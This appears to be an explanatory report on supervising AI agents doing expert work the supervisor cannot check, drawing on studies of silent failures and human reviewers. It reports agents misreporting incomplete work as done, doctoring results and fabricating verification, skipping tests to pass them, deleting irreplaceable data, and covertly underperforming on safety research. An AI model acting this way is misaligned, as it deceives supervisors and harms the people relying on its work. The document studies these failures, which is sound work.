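# Managing AI Agents That Do Expert Work Their Supervisor Cannot Do

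## What it means to supervise work you cannot do

*A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (Ferris and Bonilla, 2026) describes a woman without training in software engineering who runs a healthcare practice's scheduling and payroll platform. AI agents wrote the software on her instructions, and she could not have built it alone.

People in many lines of work are now in a similar position, directing AI agents through software engineering, scientific computing, data analysis and research that they could not carry out themselves. The *supervisor* is the person who sets such a task and answers for the result. The role is difficult because the supervisor has to decide whether to accept work that they lack the skill or the time to judge in the ordinary way.

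### Agents, harnesses and sessions

An *agent* is an AI model run in a loop. The model itself only produces text, but some of that text requests an action, such as opening a file or running a command. Separate software, called the *harness*, carries out the action and passes the result back to the model. The model then chooses its next action, and the loop continues until the model stops or someone stops it. The harness also stores the agent's notes, because a new session otherwise starts with no memory of the last one, and enforces rules, for instance by blocking any command that would touch live customer data.

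An office manager at a firm of forty hourly workers asks an agent for a program that calculates the monthly payroll from timesheets. The model requests a list of the files in the folder, and the harness returns it. The model opens a timesheet, writes a first version of the program, runs it, gets an error about a date format, changes the code and runs it again. Dozens of steps later, it stops and writes a report that the program works, that it has produced forty payslips, and that the wage bill comes to $128,000. The manager reads the report and types the next instruction.

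Real sessions are similar. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a typical session with the company's coding agent, Claude Code, has about four rounds of instruction and work. Each instruction leads to around ten actions on average, sometimes more than a hundred, and about 2,400 words of output. People make roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The manager therefore doesn't make most of the choices that determine whether the payroll is right, and may never hear about them.

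The closing report needs checking like the rest of the output, because the same model wrote it. If the model misread the timesheets while writing the program, the report will most likely be based on the same misreading.

### Two reasons why the supervisor cannot check

The first reason is missing expertise. The office manager cannot read code, and could spend a week studying the whole payroll program without learning whether it was correct.

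The second reason is volume, which is too much for experts as well. Ferris and Bonilla cite a practitioner whose weekly output grew from a few hundred lines of code before agents to between 10,000 and 20,000 after. An engineer who did nothing but read that code for a forty-hour week would have to read 250 to 500 lines an hour. Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* that human supervisors are weak partly because of their situation, since even competent ones run short of time and mental effort.

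A supervisor's options depend on whether they lack the time or the expertise to check the work. An engineer facing 15,000 lines of code can pick out the two hundred that handle money, read those closely and form a fair opinion of the rest. The office manager, who cannot read code, could not do this with even twenty lines, but could have an outside expert review a small program cheaply. Having an expert review 15,000 new lines every week would be expensive.

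A supervisor can also have one kind of expertise and lack another. Anthropic gives the example of an accountant who has never used the programming language Python but knows exactly which reconciliation rules a script must enforce, and who notices when it mishandles an unusual case at month-end. The accountant can't judge the code but can judge much of its output. Most of the supervisors relevant here are similar, in that they know the subject well but know less about the methods the agent uses.

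Lacking the time to check work can also lead to lacking the ability to check it. *Hedwig* (2026), a proposal for adjustable oversight of coding agents, surveyed 21 experienced users of such agents, and 12 worried about losing their own understanding of the code they were responsible for. An engineer who stops reading the code because there is too much of it will know the system less well after some months, and may then struggle to check even the parts they have time for.

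Programmers have given up reading everything once before. In the 1950s the FORTRAN system began to translate programs into machine instructions automatically, and checking each instruction by hand became less practical. Programmers came to rely instead on standard test suites, mathematical proofs about the translator, and later on comparing the results of different translators run on the same random programs. Ferris and Bonilla draw this comparison and note its limits. Unlike such a translator, which starts from a precise text, an agent has to infer what an imprecise request meant. It also acts on systems that change as it works, and it may alter the tests meant to catch its mistakes.

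### The specification gap and the verification gap

Zhou and colleagues divide the supervisor's trouble into two gaps, one at the start of the work and one at the end.

The *specification gap* is the difference between what the supervisor wants and what the supervisor states. Suppose the office manager writes "pay overtime at time and a half." The firm's contracts count overtime as anything above 40 hours a week, but the instruction doesn't mention weeks, and the agent writes a program that pays overtime on anything above 160 hours a month. The manager would have given the right rule at once if asked, but didn't realize it needed to be stated.

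The *verification gap* is the difference between what the agent can produce and what the supervisor can check. Suppose the manager also writes "withhold income tax according to this year's official tables." Although that instruction is complete, the program may still use last year's tables or round at the wrong step, and the manager cannot tell by looking at forty plausible numbers.

Missing expertise and lack of time contribute to both gaps. People leave constraints out of an instruction because they don't know the constraints exist, or because they know too many to write down in the time they have. Closing one gap does not close the other. A manager with a perfect specification still could not confirm that the program follows it, and a perfect check of the program against "time and a half" would have passed the monthly rule. Zhou and colleagues add that on a long task it is better to settle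 ambiguities before the work begins, because an agent that has taken a wrong course can build a great deal on top of it, all of which may be hard to undo.

### How one payroll error gets through, and what could stop it

The overtime mistake underpays one employee by $100. In a four-week month, the employee earns $20 an hour and works 50 hours in the first week, 30 in the second and 40 in each of the other two. The program counts overtime by the month, so it treats all 160 hours as regular time and prints $3,200 on the payslip. Overtime should be counted by the week, which means ten of the hours earn $30 and the correct pay is $3,300. The incorrect payslip looks exactly like the other thirty-nine.

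This is a *silent failure*, meaning wrong or incomplete work that raises no error and looks finished to whoever receives it. A crash would have been far less trouble because the manager would have known something needed fixing. Of the 21 heavy agent users in the *Hedwig* survey, 13 named subtle bugs that pass review as a concern, more than named any other.

To catch the error, the manager needs a *test oracle*, which is anything that can establish whether an output is right, such as a trusted program that does the same job, a known answer or a measurable target. The obvious candidate here is last month's payroll, which the firm's old bookkeeper worked out by hand. The manager can have the new program process last month's timesheets and compare the two sets of payslips to the cent, without reading any code. This is a strong check, but an oracle only covers the cases someone tests. If nobody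 worked more than 40 hours in any week last month, the weekly rule and the monthly rule give identical pay, and the comparison misses the error.

Supervisors often check a *proxy* instead, a quantity that is easy to observe and stands in for the outcome that matters. The manager might confirm that there are forty payslips for forty employees, and that the wage bill is within 2% of the previous month's. Both checks are sensible, but neither could find this $100 error, which is less than a tenth of one percent of the $128,000 wage bill. Professional developers use proxies too. According to *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), a paper on displaying agents' changes to the people who oversee them, developers in earlier research found generated code hard to review and often relied on signs such as test results. A set of tests can work as an oracle for the behaviour it covers and as a proxy for everything else,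 but a passing result does not show which behaviour was covered.

The manager could also check the work earlier. A *milestone* is an intermediate result that the supervisor defines in advance and can check before the work continues. A well-chosen milestone lets the supervisor use what they already know. For example, before asking for any pay figures, the manager could ask for a table of each person's overtime hours by week. Checking that table takes no knowledge of programming. If the manager remembers someone staying late in the first week but sees a zero beside that person's name, the manager can ask why.

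A milestone helps only if somebody looks at it in time. A *checkpoint* is a point where the harness or a person saves the work and holds it until it passes a check or is approved. A checkpoint before the bank transfer ensures that no wages go out until the manager has approved the payslips. Otherwise, the agent may produce the overtime table as asked and then pay everyone before the manager has opened the file.

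Stopping for check-ins has drawbacks, and few people want an agent to stop after every action. In the *Hedwig* survey, 11 of the 21 users preferred check-ins at key milestones, and 2 more wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Supervision also starts before there is anything to inspect. The developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) began overseeing their agents while configuring them and planning the work, and continued through repeated verification.

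### Capability and use in late 2026

Agents are now good enough that people give them substantial work, but uneven enough that the results need checking. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) reported that the company's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided. Success varies widely by type of task. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported that agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed on about 75% of complex coding tasks for the systems that serve models to users. A supervisor who has seen an agent do the first kind of task well has learned little about how it will do on the second, and someone outside the field might not know that they are different kinds of task.

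Agents' results also depend on how well specified the task is and how easily its answer can be checked. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, rates agents by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a human expert would need. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* are self-contained and well specified, and a computer can mark most of the answers. METR notes that agents do worse on messier tasks and substantially worse when the scoring is holistic. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of its employees. So the published figures are highest for work that can be checked reliably, which is also the work a supervisor has the least reason to worry about.

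People are delegating on a large scale anyway. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had more than 5 million weekly users by June 2026. According to OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), about 20% of them were knowledge workers outside software development, and this group was growing more than three times as fast as developers. Some were building small tools that would previously have required an engineer. The tasks are also getting longer. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026. More than one user in ten managed three or more agents at once at some point each week. Delegation appeals to people like the office manager, who gets a payroll program in an afternoon and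 would otherwise have had to hire someone or go without.

### Why AI safety researchers care

AI safety researchers studied a version of this problem before managers faced it. They call it *scalable oversight*, meaning how people can steer and check AI systems whose abilities exceed their own. Their concern was future systems, but part of the problem is now practical. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and its *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) adds that such a system could also do safety or alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend.

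If that happens, people will have to decide whether to rely on safety work they cannot fully judge. Like the office manager, they may face work that is too hard for them to follow and far too long to read. They may also lack the checks that made the payroll manageable. The firm could compare the results with last month's payslips, and an employee who is $100 short will sooner or later complain. An agent's finding that a new model is safe to release may have no known answer to compare it with, and if the finding is wrong, the first clear sign could be harm from the released model.

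## How agents' work goes wrong without a visible error

The overtime error in the payroll program came from a misread instruction. Work can also go wrong without a visible error because the agent relied on bad data, stopped early, adjusted its results, passed the tests without doing the job, or made less effort than it could have. These causes are worth separating because a check that exposes one can easily miss another. Running the payroll program twice and comparing the payslips might reveal that one run skipped some employees, but would not reveal an overtime rule that both runs got wrong.

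### A misread task, carried out consistently

A supervisor who cannot read code might have an agent do the same job several times and trust the answer if it stays the same. *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) provides evidence on how reliable this check is. The tasks were 50 real bug reports from SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of problems from open-source Python projects. For each one, an agent has to write a *patch*, a set of changes to the code, and the project's own tests determine whether the patch fixes the bug. Four models each attempted every task five times.

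| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the bug | Tasks with five patches and no fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% | 7 of 50 |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% | 19 of 50 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% | 4 of 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% | 33 of 50 |

In 68% of GPT-5's failed runs and 80% of Llama 4's, the agent produced five patches, none of which fixed the bug. Ranking the models only by how often they finished would put GPT-5 first and Gemini last, although Gemini fixed more bugs. The four models came out between April 2025 and early 2026, so today's leading models should do better on the same tasks.

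Repeating a run exposes errors that vary between runs, but a misreading tends to recur because each run starts with the same model and the same bug report. For almost every task, either all five runs fixed the bug or none did. GPT-5's five wrong patches for a task scored 0.85 on a measure of similarity, compared with 0.53 for patches from unrelated tasks. This comparison somewhat overstates the evidence for a shared misreading, since any two attempts at the same bug will touch the same code. Some tasks may also have been too hard for the model even with a correct reading. Either way, the supervisor sees five finished patches that roughly agree.

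Trying a different model helps less than one might hope. The overlap that Mehta reports implies that Llama 4 failed in the same way on 17 of GPT-5's 19 tasks, and all four models failed eight tasks on every run. Some of those eight tasks may have faulty tests. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), OpenAI audited some of the benchmark's tests and found that many rejected correct solutions.

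In a further experiment, agents had to state their understanding of the bug before they edited anything. This barely changed success rates, which went from 65.2% to 64.8% for Claude and from 44.4% to 46.0% for GPT-5. An agent that has misread the bug report will state its misreading and carry on. A person who knew what the report meant might have noticed the mistake, but no one was reading the agents' statements.

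Mehta also gave agents reports of bugs that someone had already fixed. The right response was to change nothing, but each of the four models edited the correct code in 60% to 90% of its runs. An agent that handles payroll may likewise change a correct payslip because an office manager complained about it.

### A plausible wrong input, passed on

An agent can understand its task and still go wrong because it relies on false information. *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) measured how agents react to bad information from their tools, the programs they call to look things up or make changes. Six models worked through 24 tasks in simulated settings such as travel booking and stock trading, for 1,920 runs in total. In most runs, the test software interfered with one tool call. In some of these runs, the agent got an explicit error because the tool timed out, had disappeared or no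 longer accepted the name of a parameter. In others, the call appeared to succeed but returned a wrong value in the right format, such as a number shifted by 20% to 60% or a list with an entry missing.

A separate model, which did not know whether anything had gone wrong, read what the agent wrote next and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. Agents did so in 91.3% of runs with explicit errors and 58.8% of runs with plausible wrong values. They also did so in 26.8% of runs where the tool had worked properly, so some of the apparent detections of wrong values were probably false alarms that coincided with a real fault.

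Agents reacted to each of the three explicit errors about 91% of the time, even though the errors call for quite different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond more to the error message than to the content a tool returns. To spot a wrong value, an agent has to compare it with something else, such as a fuel reading with the tank's capacity. An instruction to check every result did not help the two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 that received it. They detected wrong values in 60.6% of runs without the instruction and 59.6% with it.

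The estimate for wrong values rests on only 24 tasks, so its margin of error is wide, from 46% to 71%. The models date from 2025 or earlier. An agent that noticed a problem but didn't report it counted as not noticing, though the supervisor doesn't learn of the problem in either case.

In a long job, the wrong input is often the agent's own earlier output. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studied 2,518 runs of software engineering, command-line and bioinformatics tasks. Human annotators marked the first mistake in a run. In 69.5% of the runs with a marked mistake, the agent never recovered, and in 38.5% it never acknowledged that anything was wrong. Unless an error message pointed to the mistake, agents caught it only about one time in seven.

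Later steps build on the mistake. In the software tasks, 3.0% of steps that followed a correct step were wrong, compared with 40.4% of steps that followed a wrong one. For command-line tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Even so, 84.1% of the failed runs in these two fields ended on a step that looked correct. In the payroll example, the agent totals overtime by the month early on but may then deduct the tax and lay out the payslips flawlessly, so a supervisor who looks only at the last stage will see competent work.

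Whether an agent recovers from a mistake depends heavily on feedback from its environment. Agents on software tasks overlooked 76% of their first mistakes in their own reasoning, but still completed 72% of the tasks because failing tests led them to correct the mistakes. Command-line agents usually noticed the mistake but completed only 19% of the tasks. In bioinformatics, agents tended to miss their mistakes and leave them unfixed. In about 43% of the failed runs, Rahman and colleagues found no single decisive mistake, and the failure built up gradually. Nearly three quarters of the runs came from command-line tasks, so the overall figures mostly describe those.

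### Work left partly undone but reported as complete

In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (Redwood Research, April 2026), AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt describes asking Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to asynchronous code so that a user could interrupt it at various points. The agent wrote asynchronous versions of most of the functions but left the program running on the old ones, and it added no way to interrupt anything. The existing tests passed because the code they covered had not changed.

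The agent's report described this as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. That was accurate, but few readers would have guessed from it that the agent had not done the conversion. When Greenblatt asked how the program worked, the agent still didn't mention the problem. It didn't tell him until he asked whether it had done the conversion. Another time, an agent ran a script to set up some new computers and reported that the job was done, although the script had printed errors showing that it had failed.

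In a Reddit post that Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected for *Babysitting AI Agents*, an agent reported updating 15 files. The user later found that one of them still lacked the change, because the agent had defined a new function there but never used it.

Omissions like these are hard to see because the agent's report usually contains a long, mostly true list of what it did. Greenblatt finds that agents tend to skip the trickier parts of a task, especially where it is hard to tell whether the work is finished. He also finds that agents that have skipped something usually admit it when asked directly, for example, whether they completed the full instructions. Every supervisor should ask, since it takes little time and no expertise. A yes is less informative than a no, because when he required agents to confirm that they had completed a checklist before they could stop, they sometimes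 confirmed it without having done so.

### Results adjusted or invented to match expectations

Some agents finish the work but alter the result. In *vibe physics* (March 2026), Matthew Schwartz, a Harvard physics professor and expert in quantum field theory, describes supervising Claude Opus 4.5 through a research calculation. The calculation concerned the C-parameter, a number that describes the shape of the spray of particles after an electron and a positron collide. The aim was to correct the prediction for its distribution at the Sudakov shoulder, a point where the usual approximations break down. Schwartz chose a problem at about the level of a second-year graduate student, which he was confident he could solve himself, and limited himself to guiding the agent with text instructions.

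The first problem was that the agent said it was ready for the second stage after finishing only 7 of the 14 tasks in the first. By the end of the third day, however, it had written a 20-page draft with equations, references and plots, and the draft soon looked professional.

When Schwartz then read it closely, he found that the agent had adjusted parameters to make the plots match instead of finding the underlying errors. He had also asked for a band around the curve to show the prediction's uncertainty, which should have combined three standard sources. The agent had left out one because it seemed too large, then altered the curve to make it smoother. When he asked it to verify that the formulas agreed with simpler known results, it wrote "verification" documents with coefficients that did not appear in the paper.

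The most serious error was in the factorization formula, which splits the calculation into parts that can be worked out separately. The rest of the paper depended on this formula. The agent had copied part of it from a different physical system without adapting it, so the error was more a plausible wrong input than a doctored result. The formula looked natural, and Schwartz missed the error at first, then needed hours to confirm it. After a short instruction to derive the missing part from first principles, the agent corrected the formula and everything that followed from it.

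Catching these mistakes took years of training. Schwartz could tell that a term containing ln(3) looked wrong, and he knew which part of the factorization formula needed a fresh derivation. He also knew the field's standard cross-checks, including one that tests whether the prediction depends on an arbitrary scale that physicists introduce during the calculation. The agent could carry out each check in about five minutes, and every check revealed mistakes, but Schwartz had to tell it which checks to run.

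Schwartz is confident that the final plot is correct, but it looks similar to the doctored one. A supervisor without his expertise would have had little reason to reject the doctored plot. The arrangement still saved Schwartz time, since the paper took two weeks and he estimates that it would normally have taken a year.

His experience includes a warning for less expert supervisors. When he pressed the agent to think hard about a question, it would eventually give the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it could justify it. If the office manager tells the agent that the wage bill looks too high, the agent may find a real mistake, or it may find some way to make the bill smaller. It is safer to ask how the agent arrived at the figure, without hinting at what it should be.

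### Tests satisfied while the real requirement is missed

Tests give the office manager some protection against doctored results, but only for the behaviour they cover. In *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*, Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) looked for security repairs that passed their tests but were still insecure. Seven agent systems attempted 150 programming tasks, producing 1,030 usable runs. The team ran each patch through functional tests, then through a security scanner and a scoring rule for risky patterns. A researcher reviewed the 252 patches that passed the tests but failed a security check, and confirmed 170 as silent failures.

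In one task, a program built an operating system command from a user's text, so an attacker could insert their own commands. The agent limited the text's length and renamed some variables, but the program still built the command from that text. The patch passed the tests because they contained only harmless text.

The agent left out a necessary protection in 48% of the 170 cases. In 31% the repair created a new vulnerability, and in the remaining 21% the agent added a protection that was too weak. The weak protections had the highest average risk score, and they are probably also the most reassuring to a supervisor looking for a sign that the agent dealt with the problem. Some of the systems had a second agent review the work, but these reviewers did not stop the failures that the team traced.

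Every system in the experiment ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, and the team picked tasks to cover many types of failure. The 170 cases therefore can't be used to estimate how often current agents write insecure code. But tests that use only harmless text will pass the same insecure program no matter who wrote it.

In the command example, the agent may have failed to see the danger. In other cases, an agent changes whatever the supervisor is measuring. Mittal and colleagues quote a user whose agent, when asked to make failing tests pass, marked them to be skipped. Another user judged an agent by how quickly it resolved customer support requests, and it began marking requests as resolved before customers had confirmed that their problems were fixed.

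Tests are also unlikely to cover requirements so obvious that nobody writes them down. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of an experiment that had been running for weeks. The project then built successfully, and the benchmark counted the run as solved. Their audit found 65 unsafe actions. 75% were irreversible, and in 97% of cases the agent had not acknowledged any risk.

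### Effort quietly reduced

OpenAI described a less obvious failure in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026). Its staff had seen the GPT-6 Astra model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then tested the model on matched coding tasks. It completed about 10% of the graded items when the instructions presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when they presented it as research to make models more capable. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

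No supervisor could have recognized this from a single result. The model left most items unfinished even in the better condition, so a poor result looked like an ordinary failure at a hard task. OpenAI could measure the difference because it had matched tasks to compare. Its monitors mostly missed the behaviour. A supervisor who suspects something similar could give the agent the same job described in two different ways, though few will have enough comparable jobs to detect a difference of six percentage points.

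The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. For many of these tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors, OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right. The researchers would at least have known that the work was not getting done. The gap grew during *reinforcement learning*, a stage of training that rewards a model for outputs that a grader scores highly, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

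Agents can also put in little effort without voicing an objection. Greenblatt writes that models seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. Hong found a milder problem in tests at Epoch AI, where models tended to rely on their first attempts at research tasks and reuse existing ideas.

### Why hard-to-check work may suffer most

Greenblatt argues that most of these failures have a common cause in training. When a task is hard to check, the grader often cannot tell good work from work that only looks good, so reinforcement learning rewards both. If a model leaves out a part that might visibly fail and doesn't mention it, the grader may well score it higher than if it had tried and failed. Over many rounds, the model learns to make its work look successful, and it continues to do this in real work. He doubts that this is deliberate sabotage.

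If the argument is right, agents will oversell their work most on large, difficult tasks that no program can grade. This matches Greenblatt's experience with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. On some kinds of very hard task, he saw Opus 4.6 cheat well over half the time. He often leaves agents to work for long periods on problems near the limit of their abilities, which he acknowledges is unusual, and he expects much less cheating and overselling in ordinary software work with a person closely involved. Tasks that are hard to check are often also hard to do, and he says he cannot always tell whether poor work comes from a bad habit or a lack of ability.

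Some independent evidence supports him. Rahman and colleagues found that agents faked success most often in open-ended, science-style tasks with no automatic check. In Hong's hand-graded tests, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. The models also struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks, and preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. These tests measured the quality of the work and do not show whether the models misrepresented it.

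In April 2026 Greenblatt thought there was about a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year on tasks like his, and about a 45% chance that it would almost disappear. He thought it would very likely persist where human experts often disagree and where checking an answer is not much easier than producing it.

In the discussion of *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a commenter who works at an AI company accepted the description and had come to think the problem was more common than they had realized, but objected that researchers had feared much worse from models this capable. The commenter thought that current models do not scheme against their overseers or strategically cover up their mistakes, and that they generally admit mistakes when asked. Overselling looks more like a learned habit, which makes it easier to detect and measure.

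In his reply, Greenblatt conceded much of this, including that models generally admit mistakes when asked directly. He was less certain about cover-ups, and the absence of scheming reassured him only mildly because he had never thought scheming likely in models at this level. He had also expected companies to train away obvious cheating before releasing a model, but he was wrong.

If an agent oversells its work out of habit, supervisors should still be able to get honest answers by asking blunt questions, but an agent that hid its mistakes strategically could answer those questions falsely too. OpenAI's findings, published seven months later, don't clearly fit either description. Inventing obstacles goes further than skipping an awkward part of a task, but the cause is unknown, so it is too early to call the behaviour strategic.

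### What users report, and what they may never find

To find out which failures people encounter in practice, Mittal and colleagues used a language model to search 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, written between January 2025 and June 2026, for descriptions of agents that had handled a task in ways the user did not want. They sorted the resulting 6,623 examples into 23 categories. The most common complaint, at 15.4%, was that an agent kept running without making progress. Agents ignored explicit instructions in 13.0% of the examples, departed from the expected course of work in 11.5%, and misreported their own actions in 10.3%. An agent appeared to succeed while missing the purpose of the task in only 1.9% of the examples.

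These shares are a poor guide to how often each failure happens, because people can only write about failures they have noticed, and they tend to write about the frustrating ones. The team therefore showed short scenarios to 73 experienced users in July and August 2026 and asked whether anything similar had happened to them. The ranking based on their answers had almost no relation to the one from Reddit. Memory was also unreliable. Before seeing any scenarios, each participant had tried to recall a failure, and together they named only 14 of the 23 categories. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it.

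Participants considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. These ratings are impressions from only 14 to 17 people per category, but the pattern is worrying. Just 4 of 17 participants said an agent had ever appeared to succeed while missing the purpose of their task, and 5 said one had bypassed a security control. Both failures may be uncommon, but anyone who hadn't noticed one would also have answered no.

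## What human supervisors notice and miss

The surest way to find out how much supervisors miss is to plant errors, because researchers then know where to find them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues did this in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) with 36 people who each supervised a coding agent through six short tasks.

### An experiment with planted errors

All the participants knew at least basic Python, so they were better placed to check the agent's work than the office manager. The agent wrote its code straight into a file, and participants could read the code, edit it, run it on examples and question the agent about it. Before handing in a task, they had to get the code through automatic checks, which the researchers warned them covered only basic functionality.

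Each participant met three conditions, twice each. Sometimes the agent's code was correct and passed the checks. Sometimes it had a silent defect, which broke one of the requirements but still passed. And sometimes the failure was visible, because the code failed the checks and a comment pointed out the problem. The silent defects were all mistakes that a real agent might make:

| Task | Silent defect | Participants who fixed it |
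|---|---|---|
| Add up members' bills | Ignores refunds instead of subtracting them | 9 of 12 |
| Merge duplicate class tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 |
| Build a waiting list | Keeps a member's first-listed request, not the earliest one | 5 of 11 |
| Report the status of each machine | Keeps the first-listed reading, not the latest one | 4 of 12 |
| Build class registers | Lists each member in only one class | 3 of 12 |
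| Merge overlapping room bookings | Also merges back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 |

Participants fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects (39%). In 34 (79%) of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was nearly as high when the defect remained as when they had fixed it (4.12 against 4.30 in the first three tasks, and 3.94 against 4.22 in the last three).

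The success rate ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the defect, so the 39% figure is a poor guide to how many errors people miss in general. The tasks were also short and artificial, and some participants said they would have checked more carefully if anything had been at stake. These limitations less easily explain why participants were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

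In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) studied how well 86 Python programmers judged LLM-generated assertions, which are lines in a program that state what should be true at that point. The programmers judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. Explanations in plain English gave no overall benefit.

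Time spent and self-rated thoroughness were more informative than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on a task when they recognized the silent defect and 5.8 minutes when they missed it, although some of the extra time must have gone on the repair. Sixteen people fixed one silent defect and missed another, and on average they rated their checking almost a full point more thorough on the task they got right. Finding a defect may itself make people feel thorough. Still, supervisors probably learn more by asking themselves whether they checked as carefully as usual than by asking whether they are sure the work is right.

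### Checks that could not have found the error

In 65 of the 71 tasks with a silent defect, participants went beyond the compulsory checks, but much of what they did could not have exposed the defect.

In the billing task, for example, the program ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its code might not have revealed this, and a test with a cancelled charge would have given the right total despite the error. The participant needed to enter a charge and an equal refund for the same member and check whether the total was zero.

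Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got in each of the 71 tasks. Participants tested something specific to the task's requirements in 40 tasks, and the test produced evidence of the defect in 35 of them. In five of those 35, the evidence was on the participant's screen, but they did not realize what it meant. Participants understood the evidence in the other 30 and went on to fix the defect in 26. They fixed two more defects by other routes. The most common failure was at the first step, where participants relied on the compulsory checks or on generic ones.

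Some participants left the checking to the agent. One asked it to handle edge cases, and another asked it to write tests, which the participant then ran. This can help, but the participant still needs to know what the tests cover. A more successful participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters, tried an input that did, and saw the program fail.

After participants saw their results from the first three tasks, the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They aimed their checks better and understood more of what they saw, though they didn't check more often. Some of the improvement may have come from practice. Their confidence hardly changed despite the feedback.

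### How quickly vigilance fades

A visible failure can make a supervisor pay attention again. In interviews before the experiment, one regular AI user recalled that a citation to a nonexistent article "snapped me out of it". Another described losing attention when the AI performed well: "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

The alertness may fade after a single correct task. In the experiment, participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from six people, and the mix of tasks differed between the groups, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants did about as well on silent defects that came after a visible failure (40%) as on those that came before one (39%).

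If the effect is real, it is a problem for anyone who supervises a good agent, because one correct result may be enough to make a supervisor less careful, and a good agent produces many in a row. An office manager who has just caught a mistake in March's payroll will read April's carefully, but the next mistake may not come until September, when months of correct payrolls may have made the manager less careful again.

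### Research that confirms the agent's answer

Supervisors who cannot judge an answer themselves might try to look it up. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. The study recruited 106 freelancers and gave them 48 questions on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each of a question's two possible answers was to be correct. They then read an answer from GPT-4, knowing that the model was usually but not always right, and spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI.

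Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. Their confidence rose less in those cases, so the research had some value. But participants answered about 74% of the questions correctly and the model alone scored 75%, so they would have done just as well by accepting all its answers without research.

Participants' accounts suggest how this happened. Many took the absence of contrary evidence as support for the AI's answer. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI", and concluded that the AI must be right. It was wrong, and the participant hadn't known where to look. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes.

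Half of the participants also received a list of research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them evaluate its answer, but the lists did not help. Experts reviewed the lists for the questions GPT-4 had answered incorrectly and thought only 39% of the suggested research questions would steer a layperson towards the right answer.

These results conflict with a well-known 2022 experiment, in which Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. This seemed to show that a person can oversee a more knowledgeable system by questioning it. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts and found that, on questions of factual knowledge, people sent fewer messages in conversations that ended in a right answer (4.5, compared with 5.6 in the others) and did best when they asked the model nothing.

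Recchia and colleagues suggest that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted whatever the model told them. A person and a model working this way can outperform either one alone, even if the person never catches the model in a mistake. The evidence is indirect, because hard questions also lead to long conversations, and a second task, with questions about long stories, showed no such pattern. If the explanation is right, the benefit depends on people knowing things the model doesn't, and it will shrink as models improve.

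One possible remedy is to hide the model's answer from supervisors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which a model had low confidence. Showing people the model's top two answers raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points where the model was right. Where it was wrong, the gain was only 5 points, which could have been chance. Other participants answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answer, and they showed no such imbalance, but mainly because they lost the model's help. Where the model was right, they scored 25 points lower than the people who saw its answers.

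Recchia and colleagues caution that they tested simple methods on laypeople using an older model, and that experts might do better. But their participants closely resemble a supervisor who knows little about the agent's field and can spend only twenty minutes.

### Why a reasonable process can mislead

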